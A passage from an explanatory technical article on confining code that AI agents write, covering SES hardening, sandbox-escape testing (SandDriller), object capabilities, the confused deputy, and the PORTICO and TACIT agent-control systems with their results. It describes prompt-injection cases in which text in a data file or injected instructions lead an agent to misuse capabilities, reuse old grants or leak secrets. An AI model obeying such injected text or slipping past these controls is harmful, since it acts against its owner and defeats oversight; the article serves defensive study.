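Following all those references takes time. Agoric created an option that makes `harden()` do nothing, mainly to speed up the trusted core of its own system. According to its documentation, the XS engine has a fast built-in version of `harden()`, but V8, the engine in Node.js, does not. For a short job like the CSV script, the delay is probably too small to notice.

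### What freezing leaves unprotected

`harden()` fixes an object's properties but not the variables that its methods use, so each call to `add` on the hardened counter still changes `count`. HardenedJS, the project's website, describes such objects as "tamper-proof but not immutable or pure".

A `Map`, JavaScript's built-in lookup table, keeps its entries outside its ordinary properties, and *SES* warns that programs can still change those entries after hardening. If the host gave both guests a hardened `Map` of totals, either could overwrite the other's figures. A hardened object whose only method looks up a total would be safer.

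A compartment's global object also starts out changeable. This is harmless with one guest, but a host that runs two guests in the same compartment should freeze the global object to keep them from communicating through it.

Freezing by itself neither grants nor removes access to the outside world. A script that ran in the host's global scope after `lockdown()` could still read the API keys and send them away. Hardening a file-deletion function only prevents code from replacing it, so anyone who holds a reference can still call it.

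LavaMoat, a tool that uses SES to limit what an application's third-party packages can do, treats tamper protection and access control as separate protections, but access control depends on tamper protection. If a guest could alter the built-in methods that the compartment's own code uses, it might be able to defeat the compartment.

### Libraries that stop working

Some libraries change built-ins on purpose. A *polyfill*, for instance, adds a newer method to an older JavaScript engine. Such a library fails if it runs after `lockdown()`, but a host that trusts it can load it beforehand.

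A less obvious problem affects code that never touches the built-ins. Suppose a program freezes `Object.prototype` with the ordinary `Object.freeze`, and a script in strict mode then gives an object its own text form:

```js
Object.freeze(Object.prototype);

const summary = { total: 4210 };
summary.toString = () => "Total: 4210";   // throws a TypeError
```

The assignment would change only `summary`, but JavaScript rejects it because the prototype's `toString` is read-only. Programmers call this the *override mistake*. It dates from the 2009 edition of the language standard, which introduced freezing. In *Object.freeze(Object.prototype) VS reality* (2015), a discussion among the language's designers, one of them called the failure to fix it in time "my single biggest failure and disappointment as a member of TC39".

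The same script works if it puts `toString` inside the braces when it creates `summary`, because JavaScript then defines the property instead of assigning to it. An agent can probably make that change after reading the error, but repairing a library that the script imports is harder.

`lockdown()` works around the mistake for properties that programs are known to override. It replaces each one with a pair of functions, one for reading and one for writing, that imitate a normal property but allow the assignment. Hosts can choose among three lists of these properties. Agoric reports that its developers rarely find new cases that the default list misses. The longest list supports code produced by some common build tools, but it makes debugging "miserable". The debugger shows extra lines for every object and steps into a function whenever the program reads one of these properties.

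*SES* states that most ordinary JavaScript runs without trouble after `lockdown()`, and that the exceptions are almost always failed assignments of this kind. The maintainers base this on long experience but give no failure rate. A permanent fix would require a change to the language. TC39's *Stabilize, and other integrity traits* proposes new kinds of object protection that would mitigate the override mistake, but it is only at Stage 1.

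### Node's own flag

Node.js has had a `--frozen-intrinsics` flag since version 11.12, and the documentation for version 26 still labels it experimental. Node.js' *Command-line API* lists several limits:

- The flag supports only the root context, the one in which the main program runs. A host that runs guest code in a separate `node:vm` context can't count on it there.
- It doesn't guarantee that the global name `Array` still refers to the original built-in.
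- Existing code may break.
- Modules that the user preloads with `--require` or `--import` run before the freeze, so that polyfills can do their work. The user therefore has to trust them.

Code that runs into the override mistake under SES often fails with this flag as well. The flag could help a developer check whether a library works with frozen intrinsics, but it provides no compartments, and scripts keep all their usual access to files and the network.

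### Testing six sandboxes automatically

Until 2023, most evidence about JavaScript sandboxes came from people looking for flaws by hand, and they gave popular sandboxes far more attention. In October 2022, vm2 had about 3.5 million weekly downloads and SES had 17,550, according to AlHamdan and Staicu. Their tool, SandDriller, ran broadly the same tests on every sandbox.

The researchers chose six sandboxes that were easy to set up. Five of them (vm2, realms-shim, safe-eval, near-membrane and SES) ran in Node.js, and the sixth, ADsafe, ran in a browser. The researchers tested them with 46,606 programs, of which 41,034 came from the official JavaScript conformance tests and 5,572 from V8's own tests. These programs weren't written to escape a sandbox, but they exercise obscure parts of the language, where the researchers expected to find bugs.

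SandDriller handled each program in four steps:

1. It inserted checks wherever a new reference might enter the sandbox, such as the result of a function call or a caught error.
2. It made up to five variants of the program by adding a pattern that nine of 27 known escapes had used.
3. It ran the programs in the sandbox with a limit of ten seconds each. Every check followed all the references reachable from the new one and looked for signs of the host. These were a secret value that the researchers had placed in the host's global scope, a route to Node's module loader, and a *root prototype* (the object at the end of a prototype chain) different from the guest's own.
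4. If the root prototype was different, it tried to leave a mark on the host's copy. It recorded a violation only if this worked.

The researchers repeated the tests on three versions of Node.js from 2021: 14.15, 15.12 and 16.12. The whole experiment ran more than three billion checks in a little over 17 hours.

### Violations in five sandboxes and none in SES

AlHamdan and Staicu report 115,085 security violations and 48 crashes of the whole process. Most shared a few causes, and after grouping them by hand, they reported 13 distinct problems. They list 12 as confirmed, but six of those are in sandboxes outside the tested group, some of which they had examined by hand.

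The table below combines the results for both sets of programs and their variants.

| Sandbox | Ran without error | Runtime errors | Timeouts | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SES | 129,007 | 134,350 | 57,499 | 0 |
| vm2 | 127,257 | 132,219 | 41,634 | 82 |
| realms-shim | 130,835 | 134,438 | 54,718 | 115 |
| safe-eval | 97,564 | 129,855 | 45,824 | 35,536 |
| near-membrane | 93,463 | 127,670 | 44,478 | 39,570 |
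| ADsafe | 2,515 | 27,755 | 11,008 | 45,287 |

The violations add up to 120,590, about 5,500 more than the published total, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also gives two counts of affected sandboxes, "five out of the six" in the introduction and "four out of five" in the results. The table supports the first count, since only SES has no violations. The second is also correct if it leaves out ADsafe, as the paper's breakdown by Node.js version does.

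The number of violations is a poor measure of how bad a sandbox is, because one flaw can cause violations in thousands of tests. ADsafe's count is probably large because it relied on JSLint to reject dangerous programs, and recent versions of JSLint no longer make the necessary checks. Near-membrane's maintainers replied that nobody was using the server-side version the researchers had tested.

One bug was in Node.js itself. While guest code runs in a `node:vm` context, Node.js can create error objects that no membrane has wrapped, which made several sandboxes built on that module vulnerable. The Node.js team declined to treat this as a vulnerability, citing its warning about the module.

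### Did freezing cause the failed tests?

AlHamdan and Staicu write that SES had the most runtime errors and timeouts, and suggest that freezing may improve isolation but prevent some legitimate code from running. SES did have the highest combined total of runtime errors and timeouts, but realms-shim had 88 more runtime errors than SES.

Freezing can explain only a small part of the failures. The researchers froze the intrinsics only in SES, where about 40 percent of runs finished without error, compared with 41 percent in realms-shim and 42 percent in vm2. Most of the failures they inspected were due to objects missing from the global scope. They had given guests just two functions, one for loading helper code and one for reporting results. A longer list of endowments would have let more tests run.

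Some tests failed because SES doesn't let programs change the root prototype. But conformance tests are meant to cover everything the language permits, including changes to built-ins that ordinary scripts don't need to make, so the failure rate is a poor estimate of how often an agent's scripts would break.

### How much the zero is worth

The lack of violations in SES is good evidence, and better than a short list of advisories, because it doesn't depend on how many people had tried to attack SES. Realms-shim had a similar failure rate and also exposed fewer built-ins than vm2, yet SandDriller found escapes from it. So SES's result can't be due only to tests that stopped early.

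AlHamdan and Staicu point out that testing can reveal escapes but can't show that none exist. The only deliberate attack in their test programs was the pattern added to the variants. The critical flaw in SES's scan for import expressions became public the day before the conference where they presented the study.

The tests were also less likely to detect some leaks in SES. The host and guests share the same root prototype, so SandDriller could not have identified a leaked host object by its prototype, and it could not have marked the prototype because it was frozen. This is partly a strength of the design, since leaking a harmless built-in gives the guest nothing new. But it meant the tests could detect an escape only through the secret value or the route to the module loader.

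The study also can't isolate the effect of freezing, because SES, unlike realms-shim, doesn't build on `node:vm` and so avoided the bug in that module. Someone would have to test SES with and without frozen intrinsics to separate the two explanations.

The results also come from 2021 versions of Node.js, so they provide little evidence about version 26. SandDriller recorded 28 violations for realms-shim on Node.js 14.15, 32 on 15.12 and 55 on 16.12, so a newer runtime can expose a sandbox to more escapes. The researchers suggested that developers run such tests before every release, which would be sensible for SES.

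Finally, the SES compartments in the study were almost empty. A host that wants an agent to do useful work has to put more into them, and each addition could give the guest more authority than the host intended. The researchers found an example in isolated-vm, where any function the host shared by reference let a guest run code in the host until the maintainers fixed the problem in 2021.

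## Passing capabilities to agent code

An empty compartment keeps the CSV script away from the API keys, but also from the sales figures. To do useful work, a guest needs some capabilities from the host, and the owner then needs to know what the guest can do with them. The object-capability model makes this manageable because it allows only four ways to get a reference.

### Four ways to get a reference

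Miller, in *Robust Composition* (2006), a thesis on object-capability programming, lists them.

- *Initial conditions.* The guest already holds the reference at the moment the analysis starts. A guest in a SES compartment holds the frozen intrinsics in this way.
- *Parenthood.* Code that creates an object gets the only reference to it. If the script builds an array of monthly totals, nobody else can touch the array until the script shares it.
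- *Endowment.* Code that creates an object can give it references that the creator already holds. The host does this when it puts a function into a new compartment.
- *Introduction.* Code that holds references to two objects can send one of them to the other in a message. The message may be a function call or its result, so a guest also gets whatever the host's functions return.

Assigning a reference to another variable can move it or drop it, but never produces a new one.

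These rules limit what a guest can reach, however its code is written. A guest can gain a reference only by creating an object or by receiving the reference from an object already connected to it. If two groups of objects have no references between them and nothing outside holds references to both, they will stay separate permanently, because no object can pass a reference from one group to the other. Maffeis and colleagues include this condition, "only connectivity begets connectivity," in their definition of authority safety.

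The limit is safe but often too loose to be useful. A host function that reads the `sales` folder must hold a reference to Node.js' `readFile`, which can read the API keys. A map of references alone therefore connects the guest to the keys. To get a tighter limit, the analysis has to include what the host function does with its references. Miller recommends assuming that the untrusted code may do anything, while taking into account the behaviour of the few objects that stand between it and everything else. Rice's theorem does not prevent this, because the host's owner has to understand only some short functions written for the purpose and can ignore the guest's code.

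### The CSV job with two capabilities

For the CSV job, the guest needs one object that can list and read the files in `sales`, and one that can write `summary.txt` once. The host could make them like this:

```js
import 'ses';
import { readdir, readFile, writeFile } from 'node:fs/promises';
lockdown();

const readOnlyFolder = async (path) => {
  const names = (await readdir(path)).filter((n) => n.endsWith('.csv'));
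  return harden({
    list: () => harden([...names]),
    read: async (name) => {
      if (!names.includes(name)) throw Error('No such file');
      return readFile(`${path}/${name}`, 'utf8');
    },
  });
};

const writeOnce = (path) => {
  let used = false;
  return harden({
    write: async (text) => {
      if (typeof text !== 'string') throw TypeError('Text only');
      if (used) throw Error('Already written');
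      used = true;
      await writeFile(path, text);
    },
  });
};

const compartment = new Compartment({
  sales: await readOnlyFolder('sales'),
  summary: writeOnce('summary.txt'),
});
```

The agent's script needs only small changes:

```js
(async () => {
  let total = 0;
  for (const name of sales.list()) {
    const text = await sales.read(name);
    for (const line of text.trim().split("\n").slice(1)) {
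      total += Number(line.split(",")[2]);
    }
  }
  await summary.write(`Total: ${total}\n`);
})();
```

The four rules determine what the guest can reach. It starts with the intrinsics and two endowments. Calling `list` returns an array of text, `read` returns a promise for text, and `write` returns a promise that resolves to no value. None of these results carries authority, so no sequence of calls can give the guest authority beyond those two endowments. The results' prototypes, which would have led back to the host under `node:vm`, are frozen intrinsics that the guest already has.

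The host keeps the list of names private, and `includes` requires an exact match, so a guest can't pass an object that looks like an approved name during the check and turns into another one afterwards. Facebook was vulnerable to this kind of mismatch. The host sets `used` before it starts writing, because otherwise two calls in quick succession could both write.

The file system itself remains a weakness. A participant in *String processing errors*, an online discussion of how operating systems resolve paths, warns that the result can change if somebody alters the folder's entries before or during the lookup, and that capability-based implementations share this hazard. Here, another program could replace `march.csv` with a link to a different file after the host has made its list. The guest can't do this with the two objects it holds, but a careful host would open the files first and then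 wrap the open files.

### Attenuation

Making an object that offers only part of another object's authority is called *attenuation*. The `sales` object attenuates `readFile` from every file on the machine to a handful, and `summary` attenuates `writeFile` to one file and one use. Because the results are themselves capabilities, whoever holds them can attenuate them again without asking an administrator. If the script wanted a helper program to check the March figures, it could pass on a single function:

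```js
const readMarch = harden(() => sales.read("march.csv"));
```

Several objects, called *facets*, can also provide different operations on the same thing. Miller's example is a counter with two facets, one that can only raise the count and another that can only lower it. A host could do the same with a log, giving the guest a facet that adds lines and keeping the one that reads them.

Capabilities are more useful with agents because agents increasingly start other agents and write their own tools. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime that separates the list of actions a model can see from the authority to perform them. Loading a new skill or writing a new tool gives the model no new access to existing files or services. An agent can pass a capability to a child agent unchanged or narrowed, but never widened. A person's approval can't replace a missing capability, which protects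 users who click "allow" without reading. In Zhang's tests of the full runtime, all 33 tasks succeeded, with 0 unauthorised effects and 0 wrongful denials, each out of 119. The tasks were built for this runtime, so the results are better evidence that it follows its own rules than that it would withstand a determined attacker.

### Revocation through a forwarding object

Handing over a reference gives the recipient permanent access to the object, and the giver can't take the reference back. This seems like a serious flaw if an agent needs a folder for only ten minutes. Miller and colleagues call the conclusion that people draw from it the "Irrevocability Myth", and answer it with a method that David Redell described in 1974. The host gives the guest a *forwarder*, an object that passes each call on to the real one, and keeps a switch for itself:

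```js
const makeRevocable = (folder) => {
  let target = folder;
  const forwarder = harden({
    list: () => target.list(),
    read: (name) => target.read(name),
  });
  const revoke = () => { target = undefined; };
  return { forwarder, revoke };
};
```

The guest receives only `forwarder`. After the host calls `revoke`, the guest still holds the forwarder, but every call to it fails. If the guest has shared it with other programs, they lose access at the same moment, because they also have only the forwarder.

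Miller points out that this simple version works only if the real object never hands out a direct reference to itself, because the recipient could keep using that reference after the host has cut off the forwarder. The `sales` object meets this condition because it returns only text. For objects that return other objects, the host needs a membrane, which also wraps every result and brings the difficulties that vm2's maintainers faced.

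Revocation also can't undo what has already happened. A guest keeps the text it has read, and so does the model if the agent's software has put that text into the conversation. A read that is in progress when the host calls `revoke` will still finish.

### Hardy's confused deputy

A forwarder or a read-only folder limits how much authority a program has. Capabilities also help when a program has the right amount of authority but uses it for the wrong party. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an example from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, in a story Hardy calls nearly true.

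Users there ran a shared compiler and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a user named the billing file to receive the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the operating system checked the compiler's permission. A *confused deputy* is a program, like this compiler, that acts for more than one party and uses one party's authority on behalf of another.

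Hardy considers checks that someone might add to the compiler. It can't reject every name in another directory, because users have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Rejecting names in its own directory would block people with legitimate access to it, and the directory didn't have a name yet when the programmers wrote the code. Rejecting only the billing file would leave other sensitive files exposed. The repairs to n8n followed a similar pattern. The operating system's rules for opening a file eventually needed fourteen "ands" and "ors". Tymshare added a way for programs to choose which of two authorities to use, but some applications needed more than two.

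With capabilities, the compiler would hold one for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file would have no capability for that file to pass. Habitat Chronicles (2017) gives Hardy's summary of the approach, which is to keep designation and authority together. When they are separate, as a file name and its permission are, a program can combine the wrong ones.

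To copy a file with the Unix command `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user gives `cp` two file names, and `cp` needs the user's full access to open the files. With `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the user's shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. Miller and Shapiro note in *Paradigm Regained* that `cat` also runs with all the user's authority on today's systems, but could do this job without it.

An agent's software is also a deputy, because it uses its owner's authority to process text that may come from strangers. If a script takes an output path from a CSV cell and passes it to `writeFile`, whoever wrote the cell chooses which file the script opens with the owner's permission. If the script writes through the `summary` object instead, no text in a cell can select another file.

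But a language model partly reintroduces the problem. Suppose the agent also holds a capability to change the company's price list, which it needs for another job. A sentence in `march.csv` might persuade the model to use it. The stranger supplies only words that describe the price list, and the model matches them to a capability of its own, much as the operating system matched a name to the compiler's permission. Miller and colleagues write that removing ambient authority helps to avoid confused deputies but doesn't guarantee it, and that a deputy must keep each authority tied to its purpose. A model can't be relied on to do that, so it is safer to run each job as a separate guest that holds only that job's capabilities, and to let the model that reads the sales files write code only for the sales job's guest.

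### Confinement and responsibility

Critics have long argued that capabilities spread out of control because anyone who has one can pass it on. W. E. Boebert gave the best-known version of this argument in 1984. In his example, a program cleared for secrets can read a shared area of memory but must not write to it. A less trusted program stores its own write capability for that area in the area itself. The cleared program reads the capability and can then use it to leak secrets.

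Miller and colleagues reply that the argument assumes capabilities can travel wherever data can. Most capability systems distinguish the two, as does JavaScript, where a program can't turn text into a reference. Miller and Shapiro build a one-way channel from a shared variable and two small objects. One stores only whole numbers in the variable and the other only reads it, so numbers can pass in only one direction and capabilities can't pass at all. A host could put such a channel between a guest that reads email from strangers and one that works with customer records. Miller and Shapiro don't address hidden channels such as timing.

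The objection holds for some systems in which a capability is just a string of characters, and an API key closely resembles such a capability. Once a guest has read a key, no forwarder can take it back. The host should therefore keep the key to itself and give the guest an object that makes only the permitted requests.

A related complaint is that nobody can tell who is responsible for what. An investigator who lists every program with direct access to the `sales` folder will find the forwarder but not the guest that uses it. Miller and Shapiro acknowledge this and observe that such a list becomes useless as soon as people follow good security practice. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* presents Horton, a protocol that addresses the complaint by placing intermediary objects between existing ones, so that each party can attribute misuse and suspend access without changes to the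 objects themselves. A host that runs a few agents could get much of the benefit by giving each guest its own forwarder that records every call.

### Granting and revoking during a task

The more practical objection is that nobody knows at the start which capabilities a task will need. A developer who asks an agent to fix a bug can't say which files the fix will involve. If the developer grants too little access, the agent can't finish the work, but granting access to the whole repository for the whole day gives up most of the protection.

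In *Lingering Authority*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tests an approach between the two. PORTICO, published in June 2026, is a monitor between a coding agent and its tools. For each task, someone writes a contract listing the files and commands the agent can use from the start, those it may request later, the events that end each grant, and what is always forbidden.

In the running example, an agent has to carry a new timeout setting from one source file into a second. At the start, it can use the first file and its test. When it asks for the second file, PORTICO issues *handles*, opaque tokens that each permit one kind of operation on one resource. When the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the agent's menu and rejects any later attempt to use them. Only trusted events, such as a test run that the monitor launched itself, can end or renew a grant. If the model writes that it has finished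 a subgoal, the grant does not change.

PORTICO's handles revoke access in much the same way as a forwarder, though they are not object references inside a program. To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same times but never revoked them.

| Measure | PORTICO | Same grants, never revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Later reuse of a temporary grant permitted | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
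| Forbidden writes carried out with an old handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Forbidden effects when injected text told a live model to reuse a handle | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Tasks completed in a supplementary set | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

The results in the first three rows follow almost directly from the design, because the comparator lacks the one mechanism that could stop the reuse. Santos-Grueiro describes the write test as a check that the protocol works as specified, and says the live cases don't estimate how often attacks succeed. They do show that revocation works across files, version control and network requests, and that an agent with old grants will use them when told to.

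In the last row, PORTICO lost 11 tasks because contracts ended grants too early, didn't include a way to renew them, or depended on a model that didn't send another request. In the main set of coding tasks, it completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed allowlist. With the initial grants alone, the success rate was only 21 percent, so the agent needed to be able to request more.

PORTICO recorded no forbidden effects in 85 runs designed to tempt the agent beyond its task. A fixed allowlist had violations in 82 percent of runs and a coarse sandbox in 86 percent. But the same contracts defined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scorer counted as a violation, so the absence of violations mainly means that the monitor enforced its contracts. On 14 tasks in real Python projects, every system completed all the work without a violation, including the one with full access.

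Hiding unavailable actions from the model had no consistent benefit. In one set of 20 runs, a model whose menu left out those actions made 67 forbidden requests, all of which the monitor blocked, while a model that could see every option made 84. In another set, the model with the shorter menu made more forbidden requests, 48 compared with 39. Checking each action when the agent attempts it seems to matter much more than limiting what the menu shows.

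All of this depends on every action going through the monitor, on the catalogue correctly mapping tools to their effects, and on the monitor rechecking a handle immediately before the action if requests can overlap. PORTICO also relies on a separate sandbox to contain whatever happens inside an approved command. That matters for agents that write programs, because the example contract lets the agent edit a test file and run it. The monitor checks only that the test run is permitted, and the test then has whatever access the sandbox allows. Object capabilities inside the program would limit that access, which PORTICO does not do itself.

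### The work of deciding what to grant

Someone still has to write the contract, and if it grants too much, PORTICO will enforce it as written. Santos-Grueiro found that eight templates could reproduce 35 of 36 contract structures in a test on new cases, but did not measure how long contracts take to write or review, or whether two people would write the same one.

LavaMoat, which limits what an application's third-party packages can do, automates much of this work. A JavaScript application can depend on hundreds of packages, and hardly anyone would write a list of permissions for each by hand. LavaMoat therefore scans the packages' code and generates a policy file listing the global names, built-in modules and other packages that each one uses. Developers review the file and can override its entries. If a package already contains malicious code that uses the network when the policy is generated,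 the policy will permit that access. The method is most useful afterwards, when a new version of a text-formatting package, for example, starts using the network and the change stands out.

Granting code whatever permissions a scan suggests it needs works badly for agents' scripts. An agent may write a program that runs only once, so there are no earlier versions to compare it with, as there are for a package. If an attacker has steered the agent, granting whatever the script appears to need would give the attacker the access they asked for. The grants have to be based on the job that the owner set, and decided before anyone has seen the code.

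Endo Familiar is a working prototype of an agent environment built on Endo's technology, and the Decentralized Cooperation Foundation supports the engineers who work on it. In the demonstration, the agent starts with only the ability to read one document of instructions. As the task proceeds, it receives permission to write to one designated file, then a function that counts the letters in text and runs inside a compartment, and later a view of one directory. At each step, an observer can list everything the agent can do. The demonstration is good evidence that an agent can start with almost no permissions and still make progress. It offers little evidence about a full working day, in which the person granting permissions might face dozens of such decisions and start to approve them without thinking, as Odersky and colleagues warn.

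Combining designation with permission removes some of those decisions. When a user picks the `sales` folder for the agent in a file dialog, the dialog can also give the host a capability for that folder, so the software doesn't need to ask for permission separately. This works well for files and folders that the user names anyway, but less well for the second source file in PORTICO's example, which the user may not know about.

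### Endowments that leak

A host can choose the right capability and still implement it badly. AlHamdan and Staicu found an example in isolated-vm. The host meant to let the guest call one function, but the shared reference also exposed the objects connected to that function. The host had unknowingly given the guest access to those objects, even though the isolation between their engine instances still worked.

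vm2's read-only modules failed for a similar reason. In both cases, the host wanted to share an action and shared an object that could do more. SES closes the route through built-in prototypes, but it can't fix an endowment whose own methods are too powerful. Suppose `sales.read` returned Node.js' object for an open file instead of the file's text. That object has methods for changing the file's permissions and timestamps, even when the host opened the file only for reading, so the "read-only" folder would no longer be read-only.

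Some habits make such mistakes less likely. The host can write a new object with only the two or three methods the job needs, instead of passing on one from a library. It can accept and return only text and numbers wherever possible, and harden whatever it shares. A reviewer should look hardest at what each method returns, since every returned object gives the agent's code access to something more. For the CSV job, this means reading about 25 lines of host code, which are part of the trusted computing base, along with SES and the JavaScript engine. An endowment for a database or a web browser would be far larger, and the chance of a leak grows with its size. A compiler that tracks capabilities in types can catch some of these errors before the code runs.

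### Misusing what was rightly given

Capabilities limit what a guest can do, but they don't ensure that it does its job. The CSV script is properly allowed to read the sales figures in `march.csv` and write the summary to `summary.txt`. Those permissions also let it copy customers' names into the summary, which the owner may then email to a supplier.

The host can narrow this by attenuating further. It could replace `write(text)` with a method that accepts one whole number of cents, up to 100 million, and adds the words around it. The guest could then pass out at most about 27 bits per run, or roughly five letters. This works because the result of the job is a number. If the owner wanted a written report, the guest would need to write free text, and the host could not limit the output nearly so tightly.

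Zhang's runtime separately checks where information goes. It labels data by sensitivity and origin, and compares the labels with what each recipient may receive. Some sensitive data can leave only after a person approves that exact release, and each approval works once. Checks like these could keep customers' names out of the email even though the agent may read them and send email. Zhang does not claim that the runtime stops untrusted text from changing a model's plan, or stops a trusted recipient from forwarding what it receives.

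Neither method ensures that the total is correct. If a sentence in `march.csv` causes the model to leave out the refunds, the script will call `list`, `read` and `write` in the same order as a correct script, but the summary will contain a plausible wrong number. Somebody has to check the arithmetic to catch the error.

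## Tracking capabilities in types

In the CSV job, the owner could trust the two endowments only after reading every method the host had written. A compiler can do part of that checking if the language's types record which capabilities each piece of code can use. Like a pattern filter, the compiler can then check an agent's program before it runs and reject it for using a capability it shouldn't have.

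Odersky and colleagues built such a system, TACIT (Tracked Agent Capabilities In Types), on the programming language Scala 3. TACIT is a server that any agent can connect to through MCP. The agent sends it short Scala programs, and the server runs only those that pass the compiler's checks. If a program fails these checks, the agent gets the compiler's error messages and can try again.

### Capture sets

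A type normally describes the kind of value an expression produces, such as text or a number. Scala's capture checker adds a *capture set*, which lists the capabilities that the value may hold or use. If `fs` is a capability for the file system, a log that writes through it has the type `Logger^{fs}`. The modules in Van Cutsem's lecture held only a log but could still cause a write to the disk. In Scala, the log's type would have shown that this was possible.

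Functions have capture sets too, as Scala's *Capture Checking Basics* explains.

| Type | What the function may use |
|---|---|
| `String -> Int` | No capabilities |
| `String ->{f} Int` | Only the capability `f` |
| `String => Int` | Any capability |

A function is *pure* if its capture set, the set of capabilities it captures, is empty. The compiler infers most capture sets. If a function's body calls `f.write`, its capture set contains `f`, so the compiler rejects it where the program requires a pure function.

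The compiler accepts a value of type T₁^C₁ where one of type T₂^C₂ is expected if T₁ <: T₂ and C₁ <: C₂. C₁ <: C₂ means that the capture set C₂ accounts for every capability *c* in C₁. In the two main cases, *c* is in C₂, or C₂ accounts for everything in *c*'s capture set. So code that may use `fs` may also use a log built on `fs`, but code that may use only the log can't use `fs`. An object's capture set also covers the sets of all objects reachable through it, so a program can't hide a capability by putting it inside another object.

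### Capabilities with a limited lifetime

TACIT's `requestFileSystem` takes a folder name and a block of code, and gives the block a capability for that folder. The capability becomes invalid when the block ends. The agent's program names the folder, so an owner who wants to confine a job to the `sales` folder has to set that limit in the library.

An agent might try to keep the capability by returning a function that reads a file later. That function's type would have to refer to the capability, which has no name outside the block, so the compiler rejects the program. It also rejects code that stores the function in a variable outside the block.

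The check can make fairly fine distinctions. In one of Scala's examples, a program that writes each number in an ordinary list to a log file compiles. The same code with a lazy list, which delays the work until something reads the items, doesn't compile because it could write to the log after the file has closed. A revocable forwarder would have to block that late write at run time.

### The Classified wrapper

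Capabilities alone don't stop a program from reading a secret with one permission and sending it out with another. TACIT deals with this by wrapping private data in a type called `Classified`. The owner marks folders as classified, and reading a file in them returns a `Classified[String]` instead of plain text. An agent's program can work on the contents only by passing a pure function to the wrapper's `map` method.

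Suppose the owner marks both `sales` and a `private` folder as classified. For one month's figures, the agent could write:

```scala
requestFileSystem("/work") {
  val march = readClassified("/work/sales/march.csv")
  val total = march.map(text =>
    text.linesIterator.drop(1).map(_.split(',')(2).toDouble).sum)
  writeClassified("/work/private/summary.txt",
    total.map(t => s"Total: $t"))
}
```

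The function that adds up the column uses no capabilities, so it passes. This one does not:

```scala
march.map(text => access("/work/notes.txt").write(text))
```

If a function passed to `map` uses the file system, its type is not pure, and the compiler rejects the whole program. The result of `map` is always another `Classified` value, so a total computed with it stays wrapped. If the agent prints the total, the user sees the number on a separate channel, while the agent sees only `Classified(****)`, both then and in later turns of the conversation.

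The wrapper prevents the model from looking at a few rows to find out which column holds the amounts, so the owner has to describe the format. For tasks that require reading, such as summarising a contract, TACIT provides a `chat` function that sends classified text to a second model, which the owner trusts and typically runs locally. The second model's answer is also wrapped.

### Safe mode

Ordinary Scala has features that would let a program bypass all this. A *cast*, for example, tells the compiler to treat a value as having some other type, which could omit a capability. Scala's *Safe Mode* describes a restricted version of the language for untrusted code, and TACIT compiles every agent program in it. Safe mode has six rules:

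- Programs can't use unchecked casts or unchecked pattern matches.
- They can't use the library module that contains unsafe capture features.
- They can't use annotations that turn off checks.
- They can't use *reflection*, which lets code look up classes and methods by name while it runs.
- The compiler must track captures, including changes to mutable data.
- Programs can use global objects only if those objects are safe themselves.

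The last rule addresses the weakness in Hugging Face's Python executor, where code could reach a dangerous package through an approved one. A library author either compiles the library in safe mode or vouches for it by marking it `@assumeSafe`. Scala's example is an email function that asks the user for confirmation before sending anything. The compiler also has a list of permitted parts of the standard library, which excludes the global print functions.

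Exceptions, the errors that interrupt a program, can carry information. Safe mode doesn't prevent them because too many ordinary operations, including division by zero, can cause one. Instead, the host catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary values, which it can wrap like any others.

### Why the case against denylists does not apply

Like a pattern filter, the capture checker checks a program before it runs. An attacker can still write a forbidden action in many ways, but rewriting it doesn't help if every version has to use the same capability. The compiler tracks that capability through variables, functions and data structures, so renaming it doesn't remove it from the type. Safe mode also forbids reflection, the closest Scala equivalent of JavaScript's computed property names.

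Unlike a denylist, the compiler also rejects by default. It accepts a program only if it can establish that the program follows the rules, so by Rice's theorem it must reject some harmless programs. For example, a function that mentions a file only in a branch that never runs is harmless, but the compiler won't treat it as pure.

New language features are still a problem, because each one needs a correct typing rule or has to be excluded from safe mode. FBJS and ADsafe had the same difficulty, but their designers didn't control JavaScript, whereas Scala's developers can change the language and the check together.

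*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies the same idea in Haskell, where a function's type shows whether it can have side effects. Its file functions require a `Path` value rather than a path as text. The program can get a `Path` only by narrowing one it already holds, and a run-time check stops the new path from leading outside the folder. Haskell has its own features for evading types, but a restricted version called Safe Haskell removes them.

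### TACIT against leaks

Odersky and colleagues trust the compiler, the library, the runtime and the optional local model. They assume that the cloud model may be actively malicious, and that outside content and even the user's own request may be hostile.

The test of TACIT used a small software project with a folder of API keys, a database and confidential documents. The agent did 12 ordinary tasks with each of 10 prompt injections, for 120 trials. Another 11 trials had malicious requests. Five of these asked directly for secrets and six impersonated someone in authority. Each model did all 131 trials twice, once with the secrets wrapped in `Classified` and once with them as plain text. A trial counted as a leak if any secret appeared in the agent's output.

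| Measure | Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified | Claude Sonnet 4.6, plain | MiniMax M2.5, classified | MiniMax M2.5, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leak, 120 injection trials | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| No leak, 11 malicious requests | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| No leak, all 131 trials | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Task done correctly, 120 injection trials | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

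The wrapper prevented every leak without making the agents less useful. Odersky and colleagues say Sonnet's lower score with plain text may be an artefact of the set-up, because the model often ran out of turns or time and sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection.

The test gave the type system few chances to make a difference. With plain text, the two models together leaked secrets in only 13 trials, ten of which were malicious requests. Sonnet resisted all 120 injections without help from types. The malicious requests are the hardest part of the test, but there are only 11 of them. Even if they were independent, no failures in 11 trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 24 percent.

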